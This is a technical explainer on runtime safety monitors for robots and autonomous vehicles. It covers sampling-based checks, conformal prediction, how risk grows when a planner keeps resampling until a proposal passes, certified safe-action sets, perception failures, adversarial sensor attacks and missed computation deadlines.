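Averaging over a planner's random choices can also hide risk. Suppose the risk limit is ε and a vehicle tosses a coin to choose between a path with risk 1.5ε and one with risk 0.5ε. Its average risk is ε, but half the time it follows a path whose known risk exceeds the limit. For a randomized planner, the limit therefore has to apply to each plan the vehicle executes, not to the average over the planner's samples.

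### Testing a plan with random simulations

Monte Carlo rollouts are the simplest sampling check. The monitor simulates a fixed plan N times, with new random disturbances each time, and accepts the plan if no run fails. As with test runs, the plan's risk in the simulator is then below about 3/N with 95% confidence. The confidence refers to the random draw of the N simulations.

The bound fails if the simulator underestimates the real disturbances, or if the monitor uses the results to choose among many proposals. Very small risk limits also take too long to test, since a limit of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ would need about a hundred million rollouts per plan. Axelrod and colleagues noted in 2017 that an existing Monte Carlo method took seconds to test a simple trajectory at a limit of 1%, even with techniques that reduce the number of samples. Computers are faster now, but the number of samples needed is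 still inversely proportional to the risk limit.

#### Plans and boxes fitted to the samples

The scenario approach uses the samples to design the plan. The computer draws N random disturbances and finds the cheapest plan that is safe under all of them. The resulting plan is random too, and it fits these particular samples, so its perfect record on them is weaker evidence than it would be for a plan chosen beforehand. If the problem is convex, the probability that the plan's true risk exceeds ε is at most

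Σ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where d is the number of quantities the computer chooses. The confidence refers to the draw of the N disturbances, and ε to the next disturbance the vehicle meets. With d = 1, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N, as for a fixed plan.

Convexity requires that any average of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. This holds for a car that only has to brake before a wall, but not for one that can pass a pole on either side. The basic formula doesn't apply to non-convex problems like the second.

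To build a sampled reachable set, the monitor simulates trajectories with random starting states and disturbances, then draws the smallest box that contains them. It accepts the plan if the box avoids all obstacles. The same formula bounds the chance that a new trajectory leaves the box, where d is the number of sides. The table shows how many samples each check needs to support a 1% risk limit at 95% confidence.

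| Check | Quantities fitted to the samples | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo test of a fixed plan | None | 299 |
| Scenario plan with 20 braking commands | 20 | About 2,800 |
| Box around 12 state variables at one moment | 24 | About 3,300 |
| Boxes around 12 state variables at 50 moments | 1,200 | About 126,000 |

Nath and colleagues likewise note that the number of samples needed to compute reachable sets by simulation grows rapidly with the length of the plan. Unlike a worst-case set, a sampled box can leave out states that a rare gust could cause. Its guarantee applies only to new trajectories from the same distribution as the samples, so an adversary, or a planner that steers towards the least-tested part of the box, would invalidate it.

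### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs fewer samples because it reduces each trajectory to a single score. For the braking car, the score could be how much farther the car travelled than its model predicted. Engineers record n test runs, called calibration runs, sort their scores, and use the k-th smallest as the bound, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.8 metres, the monitor adds 0.8 metres to every predicted stopping distance.

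If the next run is exchangeable with the 99 calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it ranks among the top five, which happens with probability 5%. This holds without a normal distribution or an accurate model. A poor model only makes the scores, and therefore the bound, larger.

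The 95% is an average over the random draw of both the calibration runs and the next run. For any particular set of 99 calibration runs, the true coverage may be higher or lower, and about 2.5% of such sets give coverage below 90%. Using the 98th smallest score instead gives at least 95% coverage for about 96% of calibration sets.

Coverage also applies to a whole run, so its length matters. If each run lasts 12 seconds, an hour contains 300 runs, and a bound with 95% coverage fails in 15 of them on average. Not every failure causes a collision, because the car may have more room than it needs. But a designer who wants a risk of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per run needs about 36 million calibration runs to get any finite bound.

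Lindemann, Qin and colleagues applied conformal prediction to run-time monitoring in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022). Their monitor predicts the rest of a trajectory and uses a conformal bound on the prediction error to warn of violations. They described their results as the first formal guarantees for monitors that use common neural-network predictors.

#### When a safety filter changes the data

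Exchangeability fails if the vehicle behaves differently after calibration. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. Data on people crossing in front of a slow car do not apply to a car that accelerates, because people react to the car. A smaller safety margin may let the car drive faster, which changes the pedestrians' behaviour and invalidates the margin.

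The same problem can occur without other people. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a single state variable, x, must stay at or above zero. The filter's model assumes that a positive command raises x, but it actually lowers x. The calibration controller always gives a small negative command, so x rises and every calibration run is safe. The engineers then compute a conformal bound on the model error and add it to the filter's safety margin. To satisfy the larger margin, the filter gives large positive commands, which always drive x below zero.

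Their solution is to recalibrate in rounds and add an allowance for how much the scores could change when the filter changes. If r is the current margin and q the bound from the latest calibration runs, the new margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The constant κ limits how strongly a change in the margin can affect the model error. Engineers have to derive or estimate it, and the theoretical value grows exponentially with the length of a run.

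The test used a simulated robot crossing a maze of 17 round obstacles, where the model error was greatest near the obstacles. Each of the 20 rounds had 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs, and the margin was meant to cover the model error in 90% of runs.

| Method | Runs in which the margin covered the error | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate without an allowance | 87.2% | 100% |
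| Recalibrate with an allowance | 99.8% | 100% |

Calibrating once missed the target by a wide margin, so the changed behaviour can invalidate a conformal bound in a less artificial setting too. But the experiment doesn't show that the allowance made the robot safer, because no method led to a violation. A large model error only causes harm if it pushes the robot towards a nearby obstacle, so the error can exceed the bound while the robot remains safe. The 99.8% coverage also suggests that the allowance was larger than this maze required.

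Another approach enlarges the bound to cover any new distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses such a bound to trigger a safety override when the worst predicted outcome would break a rule. Someone still has to choose that distance, as with the disturbance bound in a worst-case check.

#### Adjusting the bound during operation

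Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the bound while the vehicle operates and doesn't assume exchangeability. After each prediction it updates the error level α_k, which sets the size of the next bound:

α_(k+1) = α_k + γ(α − e_k).

Here e_k is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate, and γ is the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_k by 0.0095, which tends to widen the bound, and a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore offsets 19 successes, and the share of misses approaches 5% over time.

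This guarantee covers only the long-run average. At ten predictions a second, a 5% miss rate averages one miss every two seconds, and the misses may be concentrated in the most dangerous moments. After a long run of successes, the rule also keeps lowering the bound until misses occur again. It also needs to observe each error, but *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) points out that a vehicle often can't directly measure the error in its dynamics model.

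Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, criticize the standard rule for responding in the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace e_k with e_k(1 + βc), where c measures how badly the vehicle broke the safety limit and β sets the weight of c, so a serious violation widens the bound more than a minor one. They report substantially fewer and less severe violations than with the standard rule.

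Their guarantee limits the average frequency and severity of violations but still allows some. This may be acceptable for a delivery robot that sometimes strays a few centimetres over a line and can correct itself. It is a poor fit for an aircraft near the ground, where a single violation can cause a crash that no later safe steps can offset.

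## Does the guarantee hold when the planner keeps proposing until something passes?

When the monitor rejects a plan, a random tree search can draw new samples and propose another. If the monitor never accepts an unsafe plan, retrying is safe, though it takes time. But a monitor that relies on random simulations or noisy measurements sometimes errs, and each new proposal gives it another chance to accept an unsafe plan. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what a monitor needs for its guarantee to hold whatever the planner does. The paper is an unreviewed draft from September 2026, with proofs but no experiments. The main proofs are short enough to check by hand, but it is harder to tell whether real systems meet the assumptions.

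### How errors add up over many proposals

Suppose a robot faces a field of obstacles in which every route is blocked, each by a different obstacle. The monitor overlooks any given obstacle with probability α = 5%, so it accepts each unsafe route with that probability. If its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of k routes passes is

1 − (1 − α)^k.

This is 0.40 after 10 proposals and 0.92 after 50. The planner doesn't have to be hostile or know anything about the monitor's weaknesses.

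The risk depends on how the monitor's errors are related. If they all have one cause, such as a map shifted by a metre, the monitor may accept all the routes or none, and retrying adds no risk. At the other extreme, the errors never coincide, and the probability of at least one error in k proposals is k times α, up to 100%.

| Unsafe proposals | One shared error | Independent errors | Errors that never coincide |
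|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to assume the last column.

Usually some proposals are safe, and the planner stops at the first one that passes. The risk is then the share of accepted proposals that are unsafe. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of selection with an imperfect checker. If a fraction p of proposals is safe, and the monitor accepts safe ones with probability τ and unsafe ones with probability f, the unsafe share is

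(1 − p)f / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

With τ = 90% and f = 5%, the share of executed plans that are unsafe is 0.6% when nine in ten proposals are safe, 33% when one in ten is, and 85% when one in a hundred is. In the last case, a planner allowed only one proposal would execute an unsafe plan about 5% of the time and otherwise leave control to the fallback. Retrying is therefore most dangerous when safe plans are rare and the vehicle most needs its monitor.

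*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this effect when language models write programs and unit tests check them. The rate of false positives, meaning faulty programs that passed the tests, rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be faulty. When the penalty for a faulty program was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero, which for a robot would mean going straight to the fallback.

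Comparable measurements for robots are largely missing. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, warns that average accuracy is not enough for a run-time monitor, because one rare region of wrong scores can make the monitor unusable if a search can reach that region. For example, a tree search that minimizes travel time will tend to choose any shortcut that the monitor wrongly accepts.

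### Stricter tests

Checking each proposal several times reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of error on each check, checking every proposal three times and following the majority lowers its false admission rate to about 0.7%. After 50 unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one has passed is still about 30%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes repeating a check on one proposal, which makes the verdict more reliable, from sampling new proposals, which is a search. The improvement also requires the repeated checks to err independently, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* cautions that repeated checks of the same candidate are not independent. For example, three simulations that use the same wrong map will usually make the same mistake.

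The designer can also limit the number of proposals. With at most ten per decision and a 0.5% error rate for each, the total risk for that decision can't exceed 5%, however the errors are related. If there is no limit, the monitor can make each test stricter than the last. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, divide a total error budget D over an endless series of tests by giving test number r the share

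D / (2.11 (r + 1) ln²(r + 1)).

These shares add up to D. If D is 5%, the allowed error probability is 2.5% for the first test, 0.04% for the tenth and 0.001% for the hundredth. Trakas and colleagues use the shares for repeated tests of a safety margin, but a monitor could assign them to successive proposals. If the monitor's distance error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a metre, the extra gap it must require grows from about 1 metre on the first proposal to 2.1 metres on the hundredth. The monitor therefore rejects safe plans more often as the search goes on.

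Their own method starts with a large safety margin, known in advance to be sufficient, and looks for a smaller one while the robot drives. For example, it tests the hypothesis that the model error exceeds a candidate margin at least 10% of the time. The evidence against this hypothesis starts at 1. It is multiplied by 1.05 after each step in which the error stays within the margin and by 0.55 after each step in which it doesn't. If the hypothesis is true, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the software can check it after every step without raising the chance of a false rejection above 5%. Starting from 1, the evidence reaches 20 after 62 consecutive steps within the margin.

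The robot can use the smaller margin only while there is a known bound on how much the risk could have risen since the test. In simulated runs through a maze, the risk never exceeded the chosen limit, whereas with adaptive conformal inference it exceeded the limit at some point in 99.5% of runs. But that limit allowed a 30% chance of breaking the barrier condition at each step. With one experiment's settings, the bound on the chance of leaving the safe set reaches 100% within five steps of the end of the starting phase. The experiment is stronger evidence that the statistical method works than that it provides a useful level of safety.

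### Certifying a set of actions before the planner chooses

Wan and colleagues propose a different remedy. Before each decision, the monitor determines a set of safe actions. The planner may then make any number of proposals, but the vehicle executes a proposal only if it is in the set.

Suppose the braking car is moving at 10 m/s, and its monitor decides every 0.1 seconds. If the car accelerates at a m/s² for one step and then brakes fully, it needs about 11 + 0.2a metres to stop. The sensor reports a gap of 11.2 metres, which would allow an acceleration of about 1 m/s². If this reading can be wrong by 0.2 metres, the real gap may be only 11 metres, so the monitor certifies only accelerations between −5 and 0 m/s². A planner that proposes a thousand different values still can't get a positive one through. If the error stays within 0.2 metres in 95% of readings, the certified range contains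 an unsafe acceleration at most 5% of the time, however many values the planner proposes.

A monitor that takes a new reading for each proposal loses this property. Suppose the real gap is 11 metres and the planner keeps proposing to accelerate at 1 m/s². The proposal passes as soon as one reading overestimates the gap by enough. If each reading has a 5% chance of doing so and the errors are independent, the proposal passes within ten attempts 40% of the time.

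The monitor's test implicitly defines the set as all actions that would pass, so the monitor doesn't have to list them. Every action in that set must be safe. The worst-case check in Black-Box Simplex meets this condition if its disturbance limits hold, even though it examines one command sequence at a time.

Other recent designs have a similar structure. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a planner proposes 8 or 16 action sequences, a model-based check removes the inadmissible ones, and a learned score can only change the order of the rest. A bad score may make the robot inefficient, but it can't add an action to the admissible set. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) applies the idea to a lunar robot whose planner is a foundation model, a large general-purpose neural network. The paper proves that the robot starts an irreversible action only if the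 action's preconditions are true, even if the planner hallucinates. The monitor ignores the planner's account of the situation and updates its records only from physical measurements. The proof assumes that these measurements are correct.

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) describes a tree search that keeps only actions that appear safe, based on a sample of the beliefs (state estimates) the robot might later hold. If an action is dangerous for 5% of the possible beliefs, 20 independent samples will all miss the danger 36% of the time. The search deletes an action when a later sample exposes the danger, but a planner that compares many actions under a deadline may choose a dangerous one before then.

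### What the certified set guarantees

Wan and colleagues prove that certifying a safe set is necessary and sufficient for a bound on unsafe admissions that holds for every planner. It is sufficient because the vehicle executes only proposals from the set, so it can execute an unsafe action only if the set contains one. The probability of executing an unsafe action is therefore at most the probability that the set contains one.

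To see why it is necessary, suppose the set contains an unsafe action 5% of the time. A planner could pick the unsafe action whenever there is one and a fixed default action otherwise. It would then execute an unsafe action exactly 5% of the time, so no bound below 5% can hold for all planners.

That planner has to know the vehicle's true state and all the measurement errors so far, which no real tree search does. A particular random planner might pick the unsafe action only once in every thousand times it is available. A designer could measure this rate and claim a lower risk, but only for that planner used in that way. The theorem therefore shows only that a monitor without a certified set can't support a bound at the same level for all planners, not that every such monitor is dangerous.

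Safety requires two more conditions. The fallback must work whenever the monitor hands over control, provided that no earlier certified set was faulty. The planner must also be unable to bypass the monitor. If a software fault lets it command the motors directly in 1% of decisions, and half of those commands are unsafe, the vehicle takes an unsafe action in 0.5% of decisions, however good the certified set is.

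The monitor's own rules can also contain a bypass. Wan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that skips its check when the planner reports high confidence, which an adversarial planner would always report. The monitor may still use information from the planner, such as an escape route, if it verifies that information.

Under these conditions, a certified set is sufficient for safety but not necessary, because an action outside the set may be safe even though it lacks a proof. For example, a car 9.9 metres from a wall at 10 m/s fails a test that assumes braking of 5 m/s², but it stops in time if its brakes deliver 5.1 m/s². For this reason, Wan and colleagues never describe the certified set as necessary.

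### The risk over a whole mission

The monitor rarely knows the exact state of the vehicle. It works with a confidence region, a set of states that should contain the true one, and certifies only actions that are safe in every state in the region. For a mission of T decisions, Wan and colleagues prove that

P(safety violation) ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η.

Each term covers one way in which the argument can fail:

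- Γ is the probability that the true state is outside the confidence region at any time during the mission.
- ε_t bounds the probability that, at decision t, the monitor certifies an action that isn't safe for every state in the region.
- η is the residual risk from the design, such as the chance that the fallback fails although all its stated conditions hold.

If none of these things happens, every proposal the vehicle executes is safe in the vehicle's true state and every handover to the fallback works, so no violation occurs. A violation therefore requires at least one of them, and its probability is at most the sum of the three figures. The bound has no term for the planner's behaviour, so engineers can replace the planner even in the middle of a mission, provided that all three figures hold for every planner.

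Suppose Γ and η are both 1 in 10,000 for an hour with 36,000 decisions. If the monitor tests actions by random simulation and errs with probability one in a million per decision, the middle term is 3.6% and outweighs the other two. A deterministic monitor can remove this term by computing each action's worst case over the whole confidence region and certifying only actions that pass. If the computation is correct, the monitor never certifies an action that is unsafe anywhere in the region, so every ε_t is zero and the total falls to 0.02%. Wan and colleagues conclude that all the statistical risk should be in the state estimate.

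Besides being deterministic, the rule has to guarantee that every action it certifies is safe throughout the region. A neural network with fixed weights always gives the same answer for the same input, but the answer may be wrong, and a search can find inputs for which it is. Engineers can prove this guarantee once, when they build the monitor, and the proof has to cover rounding errors and the code as well as the formula.

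Γ covers the whole mission, so the risk of missing the true state at any single step has to be far smaller than Γ. For normally distributed errors in a single variable, a region extending about 5.9 standard deviations to each side keeps the total risk for the hour at 1 in 10,000, but it is three times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. The region also has to cover all state variables together. Wan and colleagues note that with 13 independent variables, separate 95% intervals contain the whole state only 51% of the time.

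A wider region makes the certified set smaller. Better sensors therefore let the vehicle do more, while its guaranteed safety can stay the same.

### When two states look the same

Even an ideal monitor can't choose well if its measurements don't show which of two very different situations it is in. Wan and colleagues derive a limit for this case. Suppose an action is safe in state x but unsafe in state x′, and define three quantities:

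- α is the monitor's false admission risk in x′, the probability that its certified set contains an unsafe action.
- β is the probability that the monitor leaves the action out of the set in x, where it would have been safe and useful.
- δ is the total variation distance between the monitor's observations in the two states. This is the largest difference that the change of state can make to the probability of any event the monitor can observe.

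In x, the monitor admits the action with probability at least 1 − β. In x′, it admits it with probability at most α. These two probabilities can differ by no more than δ, because the monitor decides from its observations and perhaps some random numbers of its own. So 1 − β − α ≤ δ, or

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Suppose the planner wants to hold 10 m/s for another 0.1 seconds, which is safe with a gap of 11 metres but not with 10. If the distance sensor has a normal error with a standard deviation of half a metre, the two gaps are two standard deviations apart and δ is about 0.68. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 0.32. If the designer limits false admissions to 5%, the monitor has to refuse the safe action at least 27% of the time. At that limit, even the best possible test for normal errors refuses it 36% of the time.

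To reduce both error rates to 5%, the two gaps would have to be 3.29 standard deviations apart, which averaging three independent readings would achieve. But more readings don't help if the sensor responds identically to both states. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the road is either dry or covered with ice the sensors can't detect. If the ice limits braking to 1 m/s², the car has to brake fully at once, whereas on a dry road it could safely continue. With δ = 0, a monitor that wrongly lets the car continue on ice at most 5% of the time has to refuse at least 95% of the time on a dry road. A test tap on the brakes could reveal the ice and so increase δ, but if no possible test distinguishes the two states, no monitor can do better.

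Wan and colleagues list three ways to operate safely despite such an ambiguity:

1. The designer excludes the dangerous state in advance, for example by letting the car drive only when the road is too warm for ice.
2. The monitor certifies only actions that are safe in both states. Here the car would have to brake as if the road were icy. If it had approached more slowly, it would have had more choice.
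3. If no proposal is safe in both states, the fallback takes over. Suppose a robot can't tell whether a person behind a pillar will step out to the left or the right. Passing on either side may be unsafe, so it stops.

In the third case, the fallback must be safe in both states. The list covers only systems that must be safe in every state they can't rule out. A designer who uses chance constraints can also accept a small risk from the ambiguous state.

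*Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on sensor design, shows that certifying an action can be harder than telling two states apart. Suppose an action's safety depends on a robot's forward and sideways positions, but the robot measures only the forward one. That measurement can distinguish two states that differ in both directions, but the monitor still can't certify the action because the sideways position is still unknown. In the paper's illustrative inspection problem, a measurement plan chosen to tell states apart could test one constraint with about 8 measurements but could never certify an action that depended on it. Moving 0.23% of the measuring effort to a different sensor made certification possible with 127 measurements. The problem was artificial, so its numbers don't carry over to vehicles, but it shows that engineers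 should choose sensors according to the actions they want to certify.

### Do the assumptions hold for every planner?

The confidence region is the hardest part of the bound to make independent of the planner. A region derived from hard limits on the sensor error is valid however the vehicle moves. But conformal bounds can fail when the vehicle's behaviour changes, and Wan and colleagues point out that calibrating them on one planner's behaviour doesn't by itself give a bound that holds for all planners.

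*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) provides an example, a safety filter for robots that interact with people. The filter works in belief space, so it accounts for what the robot currently believes about the other person as well as where both of them are. In the simulated test, a car meets someone who may be on foot or on a Segway. As the car becomes more certain which it is, the filter rules out some of the movements the person might make and interferes less.

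Hu certifies the filter by simulating ten-second encounters. In 20,000 runs with an opponent trained to cause collisions, 438 were unsafe, which gives a certified safety rate of 97.34% with very high confidence. Most failures occurred when the car had misjudged what the opponent could do. Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognize starting situations in which the car's beliefs were likely to be reliable, and tested the filter only in those. Failures fell to 107, and the certified rate rose to 99.21%. The car needs a more conservative filter or a human driver in the situations the classifier rejects.

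Both figures apply to one combination of planner, filter and opponent. Hu argues that a less aggressive opponent would usually be no more dangerous. This is plausible, but it rests on experience rather than proof and doesn't cover a change of planner. The certified rate is also modest, since a risk of 0.79% per encounter gives about a 55% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent encounters. Hu's filter gives up a guarantee that would hold for every planner in exchange for more freedom of movement. In earlier simulations, a learned filter that ignored beliefs let the car complete 37.6% of its tasks, compared with 99.8% for the belief-space filter.

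The design risk η can depend on the planner too. Suppose engineers measure how often the fallback fails while the car is driven by a planner that brakes gently. A new planner that brakes hard every few seconds may overheat the brakes, so the fallback fails more often when the monitor triggers it. The original figure no longer applies, even though the fallback is unchanged. To support the bound, the design proof has to cover the hottest brakes that any planner could cause, or the monitored state has to include brake temperature.

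The theory also assumes a single monitor between the planner and the motors. Wan and colleagues say that the calculation would have to be redone for several monitors on separate channels, as in a group of robots with one monitor each. They also leave open how to compute the safe actions. With many state variables, that computation is as hard as finding the safe region.

Nobody appears to have published a reply to the draft. The bound's logic is simple, so an error there is unlikely, but no experiment shows how large the certified sets would be for a real vehicle. If they are often empty, the guarantee still holds, but the fallback controls the vehicle most of the time.

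### When engineers can replace the planner

Engineers can retrain or replace the planner without a new safety proof if the confidence region, the admission rule and the fallback stay the same and their guarantees cover every planner. Several of the monitors described earlier meet this condition under their own assumptions, but others don't.

| Type of monitor | Does the guarantee carry over to a new planner? |
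|---|---|
| Switching rule that allows for every possible command, as in SOTER | Yes, if the new planner's commands stay within the same range |
| Worst-case check of each plan, as in Black-Box Simplex | Yes, within the same disturbance limits |
| Filter with a proven barrier function | Yes, if the model and the state estimate remain valid |
| Random simulations of each proposal | Only with an error budget that covers all proposals |
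| Conformal margin calibrated with the old planner | No, it needs new calibration runs |
| Learned switching rule trained with the old planner | No, it needs new training and tests |

Engineers still have to test how well the vehicle performs with its new planner. If 99% of the old planner's proposals fell within the certified set and only 60% of the new one's do, the fallback has to step in forty times as often.

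## How do safety envelopes fail?

A guarantee that holds for every planner still depends on the rest of the system. The model has to match the vehicle and its surroundings, the sensors have to measure the state correctly, the monitor has to finish its checks in time, and the fallback has to be safe whenever it takes over. If one of these conditions fails, the vehicle can crash even though the proof is correct.

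### A model that no longer fits

Engineers verify a system against a model and assumptions fixed at design time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes deriving monitors from the verified properties so that the system can check them while it runs. For the braking car, such a monitor could compare the brakes' actual deceleration with the 5 m/s² used in the proof.

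Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, tested a monitor of this kind on a simulated delivery robot. The robot's proof assumed that no obstacle moves faster than 0.2 m/s. The robot brakes when an oncoming obstacle is closer than

d + v_max·t + b,

where t is the robot's braking time, d the distance it covers in that time, v_max the assumed top speed of the obstacle and b a buffer. If braking takes two seconds and the obstacle actually moves at 0.25 m/s, it covers 50 centimetres in that time instead of the expected 40. The monitor therefore measured the speed of nearby obstacles and made the robot brake as soon as one broke the assumption.

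A run-time monitor prevented a robot from colliding with some obstacles that were faster than assumed, but the robot still hit the fastest ones. If the monitor only reacted to obstacles very close to the robot, the robot collided even with some that obeyed the assumed speed limit. Detecting a false assumption helps only if the vehicle still has room to respond. Worn brakes are harder to detect than fast obstacles because gentle everyday braking doesn't reveal how hard the brakes can work. The monitor may not discover that they can slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s² until an emergency stop requires 5 m/s². A brake test before each trip would reveal this earlier.

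Aniculaesei and colleagues also describe ModelPlex, an earlier method that uses theorem proving to derive three monitors from a model. One checks whether the system's behaviour fits the model, and another whether the controller's decisions do. The third works out the worst consequence of a decision if the real motion deviates from the model by a limited amount.

Designers can also widen the model's bounds in advance, but this takes control away from the planner. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on a simulated racing car whose planner was a neural network. When the monitor treated the car's parameters as exact, the planner was in control 80% of the time. Allowing for errors of 20% in the parameters reduced this to 63%, and allowing for 45% reduced it to 38%. When the car also had to estimate its position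 from its sensors, the planner was in control 1.6% of the time with the 45% allowance.

### Faulty perception

A monitor with a perfect model can still accept a dangerous command if its estimate of the system's state is wrong. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) calls this a silent failure because the system keeps running normally and reports no error. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s, reacts after 0.25 seconds and brakes at 1.6 m/s². It needs 0.75 metres to stop, or 0.95 metres with a 0.2-metre safety margin. A pallet blocks the sensors' view, so they can confirm only 0.8 metres of free space, but an outdated map shows an open aisle. A monitor that relies on the map lets the robot continue.

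The risk is greatest when the planner and the monitor share a sensor. If their shared camera misses a pedestrian, the planner proposes driving on and the monitor allows it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn of the same common-mode failure in learned models that both predict the future and evaluate actions.

Giving the monitor its own sensor reduces the risk that it misses the same obstacle as the system it checks. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in a thousand. If their misses are independent, both miss one obstacle in a million. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in heavy rain that also blinds the radar, both miss about one obstacle in 10,000.

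*Certified Control* (2021) argues that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to catch real dangers, and tolerant enough to avoid needless interventions all at once. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system can be both sensitive and tolerant, but that system is probably too complex to verify. A monitor with simpler perception is easier to verify, but it will miss more dangers or brake needlessly more often.

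#### Filtering under attack

An attacker can also cause perception errors on purpose, by changing the sensor data slightly so that a neural network misjudges the vehicle's position. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, defend against this with a filter that doesn't treat the network's estimate as exact. At every step, it does the following:

1. It considers every sensor reading that differs from the received one by at most ε in each value. If the attack is no stronger than ε, the true reading is among them.
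2. Verification software computes the range of state estimates the network could give for these readings. The filter widens this range by the network's known error.
3. If the planner's command is safe for every state in the range, under every allowed disturbance, the filter lets it through. It judges this with a Hamilton-Jacobi value function.
4. Otherwise it chooses the command with the best worst-case outcome.

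In one simulation, an aircraft taxied at 5 m/s and estimated its position from camera images. The runway edges were 10 metres from the centre line. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway during an attack that steered it off when it was unprotected. The filter took about 32 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available.

For a few metres, the range of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge. The aircraft was still safe because a hard right turn was the correct response to every position in the range. The proof assumes that near the boundary a single direction of control is safe for every state the vehicle might be in. If the aircraft could be near either edge, no turn would be right for both, and the filter would have the same limit as any monitor that can't distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one.

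The filter also requires a known maximum attack strength, ε. A van that hides a pedestrian changes the image too much for any reasonable ε to cover. Rober and colleagues prove safety only for systems with a single control input, or ones that split into such systems, and they tested the filter only in simulation. Like other grid-based Hamilton-Jacobi methods, it is practical only for systems with few state variables.

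### Missed deadlines

A correct answer can also come too late. If the braking car is travelling at 10 m/s, 10 metres from the wall, and brakes a tenth of a second late, it hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s. All 34 of SOTER's simulated drone crashes involved late fallbacks.

Musau and colleagues studied a safety monitor on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, the monitor had 25 milliseconds to compute where the car could be during the next second if it kept executing the planner's current command. It first computed a rough set of reachable states using large time steps, then kept halving the steps and recomputing while time remained. Each set contained every state the car could reach in the model, so the monitor could stop after any completed round and still have a valid answer. It stopped when it estimated that the next round would not finish in time.

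The software ran on ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a program runs. The table shows averages over 30 one-minute runs.

| Computer | Speed | Average time per check | Checks over 25 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, simulated track | 0.5 m/s | 15.4 ms | 2.6% |
| Laptop, simulated track | 1.0 m/s | 14.9 ms | 2.8% |
| Car's onboard computer (Jetson TX2), real track | 0.5 m/s | 10.4 ms | 0% |
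| Car's onboard computer (Jetson TX2), real track | 1.0 m/s | 9.4 ms | 0.03% |

At 20 checks a second, a rate of 2.8% means about 2,000 late checks an hour, and 0.03% means about 22. A short overrun may do no harm, because the next command isn't due for 50 milliseconds. The onboard computer's advantage comes partly from the narrower real track, where the monitor often found a possible collision and ended its round early. The same computer might take longer on an open road.

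The collision tests used three planners in simulation. One followed the centre of the track, one steered towards the widest gap, and one was a neural network that steered from camera images. The fallback was a slower version of the gap-following planner. Each planner drove five one-minute runs in each of 12 settings, which varied in speed, obstacles and number of cars.

| Planner | Runs with a collision, planner alone | Runs with a collision, with monitor and fallback |
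|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The monitor and fallback prevented most collisions overall but made the gap follower less safe. With them, it collided ten times, all in two settings at the lowest speed, where it had never collided on its own. Musau and colleagues don't explain this result.

The fallback had no safety proof, and the monitor predicted only one second ahead, with other cars' speed and direction held constant, so these collisions don't show that the monitor was late. Musau and colleagues eliminated all collisions in later tests by making the monitor predict much further ahead, but the fallback was then in control far more often.

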